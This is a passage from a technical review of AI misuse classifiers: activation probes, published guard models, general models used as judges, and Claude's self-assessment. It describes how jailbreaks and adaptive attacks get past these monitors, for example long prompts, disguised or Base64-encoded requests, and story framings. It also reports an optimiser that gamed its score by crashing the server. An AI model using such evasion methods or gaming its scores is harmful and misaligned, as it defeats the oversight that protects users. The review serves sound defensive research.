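| Automated red teaming | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 20.7 | 33.9 |
| **Weighted error** | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The averaging probe is an unfairly weak baseline. Kramár and colleagues tuned their training setup for larger probes, and on public datasets their averaging probe did much worse than a similar one from earlier research. The attention probe is the better baseline.

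MultiMax caught nearly all the long attacks but raised too many false alarms. A probe trained with attention but run with the maximum missed none of the long attacks and flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Using the maximum in training as well cut those false alarms to 7.8%, but enlarging this probe to 20 heads raised them to 82%. The results for these designs varied a lot with the random starting point.

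Kramár and colleagues write that one version of the rolling-window probe outperforms all the language models, but its weighted error was 2.5%, higher than Flash's or Pro's. The ranking changed when they counted a missed attack a fifth as heavily and reset the thresholds. The probe's weighted error was then 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The prompted models answered only yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust. The researchers also tried eight other prompts, and none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks.

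### Changing only the design or only the data

Replacing the attention probe with the rolling-window probe, a change in design with the same training data, cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to 3.0%. Judging by the published percentages, the test contained 231 long attacks, of which the attention probe missed 203 and the rolling-window probe missed 7.

Training the attention probe on long prompts, without changing its design, reduced its miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%. This probe and the redesigned one both flagged about 1.2% of harmless long prompts, so their miss rates can be compared almost directly. The new design reduced misses nearly as much as the new data did.

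The original attention probe had flagged none of the harmless long prompts, so part of either gain could come from flagging more prompts overall. With the stricter thresholds, the rolling-window probe flagged 0.4% of harmless long prompts and missed 10% of long attacks. The attention probe still missed 92% of those attacks, so most of the improvement came from better detection.

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. A probe trains on activations, which take up far more memory than text. If a layer produced 4,096 activations per token and each took two bytes, a million-token prompt would fill about 8 gigabytes. The full set of activations didn't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

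A company that needed only one probe might accept this 22-fold increase, since probes take little compute to train. But Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation error, which makes the increase more of a burden. They found that changing the design helped far more than choosing the best starting point.

They did not report results for a rolling-window probe trained on long prompts, so it's unclear how much better a developer could do by changing both the probe's design and its training data.

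### Where the substitution stops

Design could replace data here because the researchers knew how the long prompts differed from the short ones. The harmful request was the same, with much more harmless text around it, and taking a maximum makes the extra text matter less. RETVec's developers had similarly built their knowledge of misspellings into a text encoder. But real attackers may scatter a request through a long document, as in the reconstruction attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, in which case no ten-token window has to look harmful.

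The new design helped less with other differences between training and use. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and it did no better than the attention probe on existing jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data to work across many kinds of prompt.

They still needed long prompts for testing. On short attacks, the attention probe missed 10.0% and flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts, while the rolling-window probe missed 8.6% and flagged 0.7%. A developer who saw only those results would have had little reason to prefer the new design, and might have released a probe that missed most long attacks.

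On public datasets, where training and test data came from the same sources, the new rolling-window probe did no better than the attention probe, with a median AUROC of 0.979 against 0.983. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested texts of at most 512 tokens and got the best results by reading only the last token, with an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for taking the maximum across tokens and 0.853 for averaging them. Developers should therefore choose between these designs by testing them on prompts of the length the probe will receive.

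Other design changes have helped without new training data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added a short text after each prompt before the probe read the activations. This raised a MultiMax-style probe's AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Results are mixed on which activations a probe should read. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports gains of 7% to 12% from reading the outputs of individual components within a layer, while *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found almost no difference.

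### Letting Flash decide the uncertain cases

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a prompted language model in a cascade. The probe's classification is final when its score is very low or very high, and the language model classifies the cases in between. Anthropic's first stage, by contrast, can clear an exchange but not block one by itself.

Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending even more prompts to Flash made the results worse, which means the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. Flash was also a better second stage than Pro at every level of spending, even though the cost estimates left out the text Pro generates while reasoning.

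The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Most combinations have overlapping error ranges, and the researchers compared many thresholds on the test data, which tends to overstate the accuracy of the best one. They also give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. A cost of 2% could fit either figure if those prompts were shorter than average.

### An automated search for better designs

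The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from a plain attention probe, it produced about 2,500 designs. An early one was MultiMax with an extra set of weights for combining the heads. The final one used both the highest and the lowest values in the prompt.

This closed about half of the gap between the attention probe and a perfect score on the search's own measure. In the main tests, the weighted error fell from 3.5% to 2.5%, a smaller improvement than the researchers had expected. They think some of the early progress came from lucky random starting points. The search's final design performed about as well as the rolling-window probe, which people had designed.

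AlphaEvolve's designs were not trained on long prompts, but the search scored them on some, which provided information about the long-prompt problem that an ordinary short-prompt test would not have. Kramár and colleagues retrained the designs on their final data and got strong results with a different model and other datasets, which makes it less likely that the designs merely suited the prompts used in the search.

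### Attacks that the new designs did not stop

Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Against the stories written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of attacks and the old attention probe missed 43.4%. Another model checked that Gemini's answers were at least as harmful as an unrestricted model's answers to the original requests, so the stories were not just harmless rewrites.

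These stories were a fairly weak form of adaptive attack. The first version of the red-teaming system made up to ten attempts, with feedback after each one on whether it had got past the monitor. This worked no better than making the same number of fresh first attempts, so the final test used one attempt per request. AlphaEvolve improved the instructions for writing the stories, raising the success rate from 20% to 26%. In an early run, the researchers had counted a missing response as a success, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by writing jailbreaks so long that they crashed the server.

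Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three real-time defences against jailbreaks in a model released in October 2026. The first analyses the request and the conversation. The second uses internal components, possibly probes, to catch harmful inputs that look innocent. The third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that becomes harmful, which a probe that reads only the prompt can't do.

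## Published guard models: conflicting evidence on size and a drop on unfamiliar prompts

Anthropic and Google keep the classifiers that protect their own chatbots private, so outsiders can't rerun those experiments. But anyone can download and test a published guard model. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian each come in several sizes, so researchers can compare larger and smaller versions. Three studies that did this disagree about whether the larger versions are better.

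### Three tests with different winners

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Most of the prompts came from public collections, and 145 were new. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on examples that language models had written from the safety policies of companies and regulators. Each harmful example had a harmless counterpart on the same topic. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The guards also judged the reasoning and final answers that four reasoning models wrote in response.

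Each cell gives the smaller version's score first. The columns use different measures and prompts, so only the two scores within a cell are comparable.

| Family | Sizes (billion parameters) | Accuracy, Young | F1, Kang and colleagues | F1 on prompts, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 and 8 | 59.9 / 48.4 | 48.5 / 42.3 | 48.4 / 73.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 and 9 | 62.4 / 54.7 | about 7 / 22 | 49.4 / 60.5 |
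| Granite Guardian | 3 and 5 | – | 77.4 / 74.9 | – |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 and 8 | – | – | 85.5 / 88.4 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 and 8 | – | – | 83.5 / 91.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 and 8 | – | – | 88.2 / 88.3 |

PolyGuard, a guard model, is unrelated to the POLY-GUARD test. Kang and colleagues concluded that scale alone does not guarantee better moderation, but they excluded ShieldGemma from that comparison because both versions performed so badly. The larger ShieldGemma had the higher F1 in every subject area they tested.

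In the last column, the larger version in each family scored higher, though the difference was negligible for YuFeng-XGuard. The choice of family mattered more than size. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 66.5 on the same prompts, 19 points below a Qwen3Guard model one-twentieth its size.

### What thresholds and instructions can explain

Accuracy in Young's test favors guards that flag many prompts, because 64.7% of the prompts are harmful. A guard that flagged everything would score 64.7%, more than either version of Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma. The small Llama Guard caught 57.6% of harmful prompts but cleared only 64.1% of harmless ones, while the large one caught 21.8% and cleared 97.3%. If half the prompts had been harmless, the two would have scored almost the same, at 60.9% and 59.6%.

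The small Llama Guard's lead in the POLY-GUARD test is even less meaningful. With d for the detection rate, precision follows from the published scores:

precision = F1 · d / (2d − F1)

On private messages, the small version had an F1 of 46.7% and a detection rate of 44.1%, so its precision was about 50%. That is no better than chance, since half the examples were harmful. The large version's precision was about 80% on the same messages and 98% on cybersecurity. Its average F1 was lower than the small version's because it flagged so few examples, and it caught only 7.5% of the harmful ones about code. With a lower threshold, its average F1 might have been well above the small version's.

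Granite Guardian shows a similar trade-off. On legal topics, the 3-billion-parameter version caught 74% of harmful examples and the 5-billion-parameter version caught 51%, but their false-positive rates work out to about 11% and 1%, respectively. These figures don't show which version would catch more at the same false-positive rate.

How a guard is configured can also matter more than its size. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and operators can choose a strict setting that counts controversial text as harmful. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a study of Chinese-language guards, tested this setting. In one group of harm categories, it raised the F1 of the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, from 51 to 72. The 4-billion-parameter model scored only slightly higher on the same setting, at 76.

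The ShieldGemma result is harder to explain by a difference in thresholds. In Young's test, the small version caught 44.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while the large version caught 32.2% and wrongly flagged 4.1%. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful prompts, but normally with more false alarms for each one caught. If the large version's threshold were lowered until it wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts, it would therefore catch at most about 45% of harmful ones, about the same as the small version.

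The instructions that testers give a guard could explain the gap between the two ShieldGemma sizes. Young tried seven instruction formats on five guards, and the small ShieldGemma's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a much larger difference than the one between the two sizes. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only about 1 point. Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma flagged far too many harmless prompts, the opposite of its behaviour in the other two tests. Their scores imply that less than half of the prompts the small version flagged were harmful, although about 57% of all the prompts were. Random flagging would have been more accurate, so the guard probably received instructions it couldn't follow, or the testers misread its output.

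### The drop on new prompts

In Young's tests, all ten guards were less accurate on the 145 new prompts than on the public ones. Most of the new prompts disguise a request as academic research, security testing or customer service. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard overall, fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of more than 30 points with no change in ability. Detection rates avoid this problem and can be estimated from the published figures. The last column gives ranges because it is unknown how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard cleared.

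| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | about 48% | 22–30% |
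| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

The large Llama Guard's 26-point drop in accuracy does not reflect worse detection, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The drop is real and large for the three strongest guards. The small ShieldGemma has no advantage over the large one on the new prompts.

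The sample of new prompts is small, but Young's margin of error, 8.2 points either way, is far less than Qwen3Guard's drop. A bigger problem is that Young designed the prompts around framings expected to get past guards, so they don't represent what attackers typically send. Some are also harmful only by a broad definition, such as a customer's request for a late refund because a grandmother has died, or a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. Guards allowed more than 80% of the prompts in the categories these come from, which Young counts as a failure. The people who labelled the prompts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, but a guard's developer might reasonably have chosen to allow many of them.

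Young suggests Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for settings where new attacks are likely, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. That small drop is weak support for the recommendation. The guard let through 12.5% of the harmful prompts but was counted as catching only 49.9%, most likely because many of its replies contained no readable verdict. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and once wrote a fake news article on request. An operator could avoid this failure by reading the probability the model gives to the label "unsafe" instead of letting it write a reply.

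The ranking changes again under deliberate attack. Kang and colleagues took harmful examples that five strong guards had all caught, then added text that a program had repeatedly revised to get past them. The attacks succeeded 92.8% of the time against the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian and 19.8% against WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard from the research institute Ai2. Yet WildGuard's detection rate had roughly halved on Young's new prompts, so resistance to one kind of unfamiliar attack is evidently a weak predictor of resistance to another.

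### Test leakage

Guards might also do better on public prompts because their training data included those prompts. This is called test leakage, or contamination, and the test then measures memory. It can happen without intent to cheat, for example when a developer collects jailbreaks from the web or takes ideas for synthetic data from a public benchmark.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used detector with 184 million parameters got an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on harmful requests from a benchmark published after the detector's release. Leakage of test examples into the training data may explain the perfect score. The zero may have another cause, because developers build such detectors mainly to catch attempts to override a model's instructions, and a plain request for something harmful contains no such attempt.

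Developers can check for copied text by searching the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes such a check for a guard that monitors AI agents. Short phrases overlapped, as they do in any two English texts, but no run of ten or more words did. The check would miss a paraphrased or translated test prompt. Outsiders can't run it on most of the guards here, because Meta, Google and Alibaba trained them partly or wholly on private data.

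Young acknowledges that the gap does not prove leakage, since the new prompts also differ from the public ones in style. A tester could separate the two explanations by writing new prompts in the same style as the public ones. If a guard's detection rate fell on those too, the guard had probably memorised the originals. If the rate did not fall, the cause would be distribution shift, and the remedy would be to train on more disguises of the new kind.

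The TRACE test also has a leakage problem. Its harmful prompts come from S-Eval, a public dataset that Alibaba used to train another guard, Octopus. Even so, Octopus, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 82.6 on prompts, below the smallest Qwen3Guard. All the harmless prompts come from WildChat, so a guard could also score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

### More training data on the same base model

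One comparison in the TRACE test is relevant to the role of training data. Alibaba built Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B on the same general model, Qwen3-8B, but trained the first on 1.19 million examples and the second on 2.80 million.

| Guard | Training examples | F1 on prompts | F1 on reasoning | F1 on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 1.19 million | 85.5 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
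| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 2.80 million | 88.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1.19 million | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 2.80 million | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter guard with more data did much better on reasoning and somewhat better on final answers, but no better on prompts. On reasoning, even the small YuFeng-XGuard slightly beat a Qwen3Guard 13 times its size. Wu and colleagues call the effect of data "suggestive rather than causal", because data quality, labelling and training details may also have differed. YuFeng-XGuard was also trained to explain its verdicts, so its training task differed too. Several of its developers had also worked on S-Eval, so its training data may resemble the test, but that should have helped most on prompts, where it had no lead.

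More training data doesn't guarantee a higher score. WildGuard, trained on about 87,000 examples, scored 86.4 on prompts, slightly ahead of an NVIDIA guard model of similar size trained on about 515,000.

### Changing size while keeping the training fixed

Even guard models in the same family rarely differ only in size. Meta built the small Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3.2 and the large one on Llama 3.1. Some developers have better isolated the effect of size by applying one training method to several sizes of a model.

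*StepSafe* (2026) describes a guard that decides when to stop an AI agent from taking a harmful step. Trained on the same data with the same settings, the 4-billion-parameter version was right 76.5% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version 77.2%. Accuracy varied by about half a point between training runs of the smaller version, so the 0.7-point difference could be chance. Before this training, the two models scored 64.2% and 68.0%. Training the smaller model therefore added about 12 points, while doubling its size without training added about 4. After training, the larger version stopped more attacks but also let the agent complete less useful work, which resembles the effect of lowering the threshold for stopping a step.

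*UniGuard* (2026) likewise reports only marginal gains from increasing a guard's size from 0.6 billion to 4 or 8 billion parameters. Its training method was designed to help guards handle formats not seen in training, and the larger guards also performed much better than the published versions they started from. *PGuard* (2026) tested a wider range of sizes, using one training recipe on Qwen models of 8 billion to 122 billion parameters, and reports that the benefit of a larger model varied by task.

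By contrast, *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that performance rose strongly with size, especially on manipulative prompts and across languages, and that guards with 4 billion parameters or fewer struggled with reworded attacks. The TRACE results partly support this, as the larger YuFeng-XGuard scored almost 8 points higher than the smaller one on reasoning but hardly any higher on prompts. Reasoning may be harder to judge because a model can discuss a harmful method at length before refusing to help. But larger guards were not consistently better when attackers encoded their prompts, for example in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. On the reasoning that followed such prompts, PolyGuard's F1 fell from 38 for the small version to 15 for the large one, while YuFeng-XGuard's rose from 6 to 39.

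### Small guards that match larger ones

The best-documented small guard is GLiGuard, which has 0.3 billion parameters. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained it on the same public dataset as WildGuard, adding labels from GPT-4.1 for the type of harm and the jailbreak method. Most guard models generate their verdict one token at a time. GLiGuard instead takes the text and the list of possible labels together and scores all the labels in a single pass.

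| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 on prompts | Average F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 |

The comparison with WildGuard is the most informative because the two models share most of their training data. A different design compensated, on average, for a more than twentyfold difference in size. The extra labels helped only slightly. Using the predicted type of harm to override the main verdict raised the average score on prompts by 0.7 points and left the average on answers unchanged.

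The averages do not show GLiGuard's weakness on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that look harmful. GLiGuard scored 74.3 on it and WildGuard scored 94.7. A large model may still be worth using for these cases, as Anthropic's experience with expert chemistry questions also suggests. All nine tests were public, and one came from the same source as the training data, so GLiGuard may share WildGuard's trouble with unfamiliar prompts.

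*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports that a 300-million-parameter model did better than a 7-billion-parameter one trained on the same data. The smaller model's F1 score was 0.79 against the larger model's 0.74 on WildGuard's test, and 0.23 against 0.21 on ToxicChat's real chatbot prompts. This is weak evidence against larger models, because something had gone wrong with both models on ToxicChat, where a small RoBERTa model had reached 0.72 two years earlier. The shared learning rate may also have been too high for the larger model, since the team later trained another 7-billion-parameter model at one-fifth that rate.

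The Apple team's experiments with data are more useful. The small model's F1 on ToxicChat was 0.59 with 100,000 synthetic examples added to its training set and 0.55 with a million. The researchers then used numerical summaries of meaning to measure how closely each synthetic example resembled real ToxicChat prompts, and dropped those below a cut-off. Training on the remaining examples raised F1 to 0.77. Realism helped more than quantity here, although a filter tuned to ToxicChat may not help on another company's traffic. The small model also scored well below the best published result on OpenAI's moderation test, perhaps because its training data covered fewer kinds of harm.

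On a narrow task, training can make up for a much larger difference in size. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to name the type of harm in posts about mental health. It averaged 86% on the three types with the most data, compared with 84% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama given only a few examples in its instructions. The researchers did not train the larger model, so the comparison doesn't show how much size would help after training. ChatGPT wrote both the training and test posts, which makes them unusually alike.

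### Why size helps on one test and not on another

A larger model can fit its training examples more closely without learning anything about attacks they don't cover. Suppose a share q of a test's harmful prompts resembles the training data, and a guard catches a fraction a of those and b of the rest:

detection rate = q · a + (1 − q) · b

A hypothetical small guard catches 85% of familiar attacks and 30% of unfamiliar ones, while a large guard catches 93% and 30%. On a public test where 90% of attacks are familiar, the small guard would catch 79.5% and the large one 86.7%. On a new test where only 10% are familiar, they would catch 35.5% and 36.3%, a difference too small to detect with 145 prompts. Comparing the same two guards would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether size helps, depending on the test.

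Young goes further and suggests that larger guards may generalise worse because they memorise more, but the detection rates don't support this. On the new prompts, the small ShieldGemma's rate fell more than the large one's, and the large Llama Guard's barely fell. The three guards with the steepest falls all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the study tested no smaller versions trained in the same way, so it can't show whether size caused the falls.

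Larger models can also handle unfamiliar attacks better if their training data is varied enough. This was true of Anthropic's input classifiers and Howe and colleagues' models, which were trained on many altered or disguised texts. A developer choosing between two sizes of a published guard can't assume that its training data was as varied, and would learn more by testing both sizes on recent prompts from their own service, with thresholds set to the same false-positive rate.

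## Large general models as classifiers: the strongest case for scale

Most published guard models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and within that range a larger version is not reliably better. The most capable general models are usually much larger. Some researchers argue that prompting one of these to act as a classifier works better than training a dedicated guard model, because recognising misuse takes much the same ability as answering the request. A classifier has to decode Base64 to detect that an encoded message asks for malware, and it needs some knowledge of chemistry to tell whether a story contains usable instructions. No training set can include every future kind of misuse, but a general model may be able to recognise a new kind using its existing knowledge. If this is right, classifiers should get better whenever general models do, even without new safety data.

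### Guards against models that were simply asked

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested this idea in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, a study for CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. The "bitter lesson" is the view that general methods using more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. They used their benchmark, BELLS, to compare five guards on the market with six general models, which they told to output only 1 for a harmful prompt or 0 for a harmless one.

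They started with 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, the last divided equally among 11 types of harm. They also tested 4,165 disguised versions of harmful requests. Of these, 3,557 used stories or role-play, 548 altered the text itself, for example by reversing or encoding it, and 60 came from a program that refines an attack over repeated attempts. The BELLS score gives half its weight to detection and half to avoiding false alarms:

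score = ¼ · direct requests caught + ¼ · disguised requests caught + ½ · (1 − false-positive rate)

The table corrects two column headings that the study appears to have swapped, judging by its separate results for each type of harm.

| System | Direct requests caught | Disguised requests caught | Harmless prompts flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
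| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (guard) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit (guard) | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
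| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

Every general model outscored every guard, but the size of the lead depends on which requests you count. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed mainly to detect jailbreaks, so they miss nearly all plain requests for something harmful. On disguised requests, LLM Guard did better than DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large without flagging any of the harmless prompts. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that a real filter has to handle both kinds of request. They also found that these two guards were poor at telling harmful disguised prompts from harmless ones, which suggests that the guards detect the disguise more than the harm. The BELLS score leaves out harmless disguised prompts.

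Comparing systems with similar false-positive rates is fairer. In one such pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught far more requests than LangKit, both direct and disguised. In another, DeepSeek V3 caught many more direct requests than Prompt Guard, but its lead on disguised ones was within the margin of error.

Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained for content moderation, is a fairer comparison for direct requests. It caught about 63% of them on average across the 11 types of harm, while the general models caught 75% to 86%. The exception was requests for expert advice, where Llama Guard caught 46.7% and no general model caught more than 30%, probably because the general models' standard for whether such requests are harmful differs from the benchmark's. The study gives no false-positive rate for Llama Guard, so some of the overall gap could exist because the general models flag all requests more readily,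 including harmless ones.

The best of the five guards, NVIDIA's NeMo, was a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. GPT-4 with a one-line instruction caught about as many direct requests and somewhat more disguised ones, and raised less than a tenth as many false alarms. This is good evidence that the underlying model's ability matters, though GPT-4 had an advantage because it had drafted the benchmark's labels, which people then reviewed.

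Even GPT-4's false-positive rate would be too high for blocking live traffic. It flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts, including questions as easy as whether the chatbot likes going to the movies. The study also can't show how much size contributes, because most suppliers keep their parameter counts secret. General ability does not guarantee a usable classifier. The researchers excluded the general Llama models they tested because these failed to give a harmful-or-harmless answer more than half the time.

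The follow-up paper, *BELLS-O* (2026), narrows the original claim. On ordinary content moderation, specialised classifiers matched the best general models and responded much faster. On disguised attacks, only general models had both a high detection rate and an acceptable false-positive rate, but they were slower and more expensive. Two dedicated detectors did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

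Fine-tuning can also make a smaller model outperform a larger one, as Anthropic's fine-tuned Haiku classifiers did against a prompted Sonnet. Even among prompted models, the more capable one is not always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse than Flash in Google's main test. Developers can combine general ability with special training. Anthropic describes its live classifiers as prompted or fine-tuned Claude models, and Mariaccia and colleagues see such classifiers as consistent with their argument.

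### Answering requests they judge harmful

General models sometimes answer requests that they themselves classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it had correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Mariaccia and colleagues call this "metacognitive incoherence". *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post about the study, gives the example of Grok, which will generally say that a question is harmful when asked to judge it, but will "happily answer" the same question when a user asks it directly.

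Some of these answers may have been reasonable, since a model limited to the labels 0 and 1 may label a mildly risky question harmful and still answer it carefully. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a chatbot often can recognise misuse but doesn't use that knowledge when replying. A developer could therefore improve safety without a better model by having the existing one check for misuse in a separate step.

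### How Claude assesses its own conversations

Anthropic has used such a step since June 2026, but runs it after the reply instead of before. In the self-assessment method of Zhang and colleagues, the system adds a short instruction to the conversation after Claude responds. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The user does not see this exchange, and it does not become part of the later conversation.

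Self-assessment takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. As a language model reads and writes, it calculates lists of numbers for each token and uses them to produce later tokens. The server keeps these numbers in memory, in the KV cache. To assess the conversation, Claude therefore only has to read the new instruction and write a short answer, whereas a separate classifier has to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

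For the average Claude.ai exchange that Sharma and colleagues measured, having an equally expensive second model read everything would add about 89% to the cost of answering. A 50-token self-assessment instruction and a 10-token verdict would add less than 0.5%. The true figure is higher because Claude still has to access the stored conversation for each new token. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation on live traffic at under 2%.

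According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude for this task rather than simply asking a general model for its opinion. Anthropic first had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, apply the full safety rules to conversations and write assessments of them, then trained Claude to produce similar ones. The training penalised errors only in the assessment, so that Claude would not learn to imitate the harmful conversation before it. A second stage of reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for correct formatting, correct verdicts on harm and refusal, and priority scores close to those of the stronger model.

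### Whether quality rises with ability

The strongest evidence for scale in this work comes from a comparison of four model sizes, in which the smallest caught about 16% of harmful conversations and the largest caught 96%, at a 1% false-positive rate. Size mattered far less within most families of published guards. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% and the 96% probably come from different models or tests, so the trend across sizes is more informative than either figure.

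Another experiment tested whether Claude had only learned to recognise the kinds of harm in its training examples. Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the self-assessment training, and detection of the missing type hardly fell. For fraud, it stayed between 80% and 90% or higher. This supports the argument from general ability, because Claude could detect a kind of harm that this training had left out. But fraud was not new to Claude. Presumably, its pretraining data covered fraud and it had also learned to refuse requests for help with it.

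All these detection rates measure agreement with another model, not with confirmed cases of harm. If the stronger classifier catches a share y of all harmful conversations, and self-assessment catches 78% of those, its true detection rate lies in this range:

0.78y ≤ true detection rate ≤ 0.78y + (1 − y)

The range is 70% to 80% when y is 90%, and 39% to 89% when y is 50%. The formula assumes that all of the stronger classifier's flags are correct, which is unlikely.

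Measuring agreement with a stronger model's labels could also exaggerate the benefit of scale. Claude learned self-assessment from such labels, and Zhang and colleagues also tested it against such labels. A larger student model may be better at reproducing the stronger model's verdicts, including its mistakes. Independent experts could check this by labelling a sample of conversations, including some that both models had cleared.

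A model can flag many more chats than reviewers confirm as misuse. Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biology in contractor chats after discovering that its biological-weapons filters had been off for them. The Next Web reports that Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Many of the flagged transcripts may well have contained dangerous material, but Sonnet could not identify from the text who was asking and why.

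### A judge that has already been persuaded

Self-assessment also lacks the independence of a separate classifier. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that if a prompt has persuaded Claude to help, Claude must then judge the conversation with that prompt still in context. A small external guard understands less, but the attacker has not spent the conversation trying to persuade it. An attacker who knew about the hidden instruction could also write text meant to influence the verdict.

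The BELLS results are somewhat reassuring, since models often recognised harm in requests that they would answer. But the models were classifying single prompts, not long conversations in which they had already agreed to help. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safety fell as low as 15% when a user kept up the pressure for 101 turns. Earlier concessions stay in the conversation and may encourage the model to make more. The study measured replies, not verdicts, so it shows only where self-assessment might be least reliable. A direct test would compare verdicts on successful jailbreaks from two copies of the same model, one continuing the conversation and the other reading it as a transcript.

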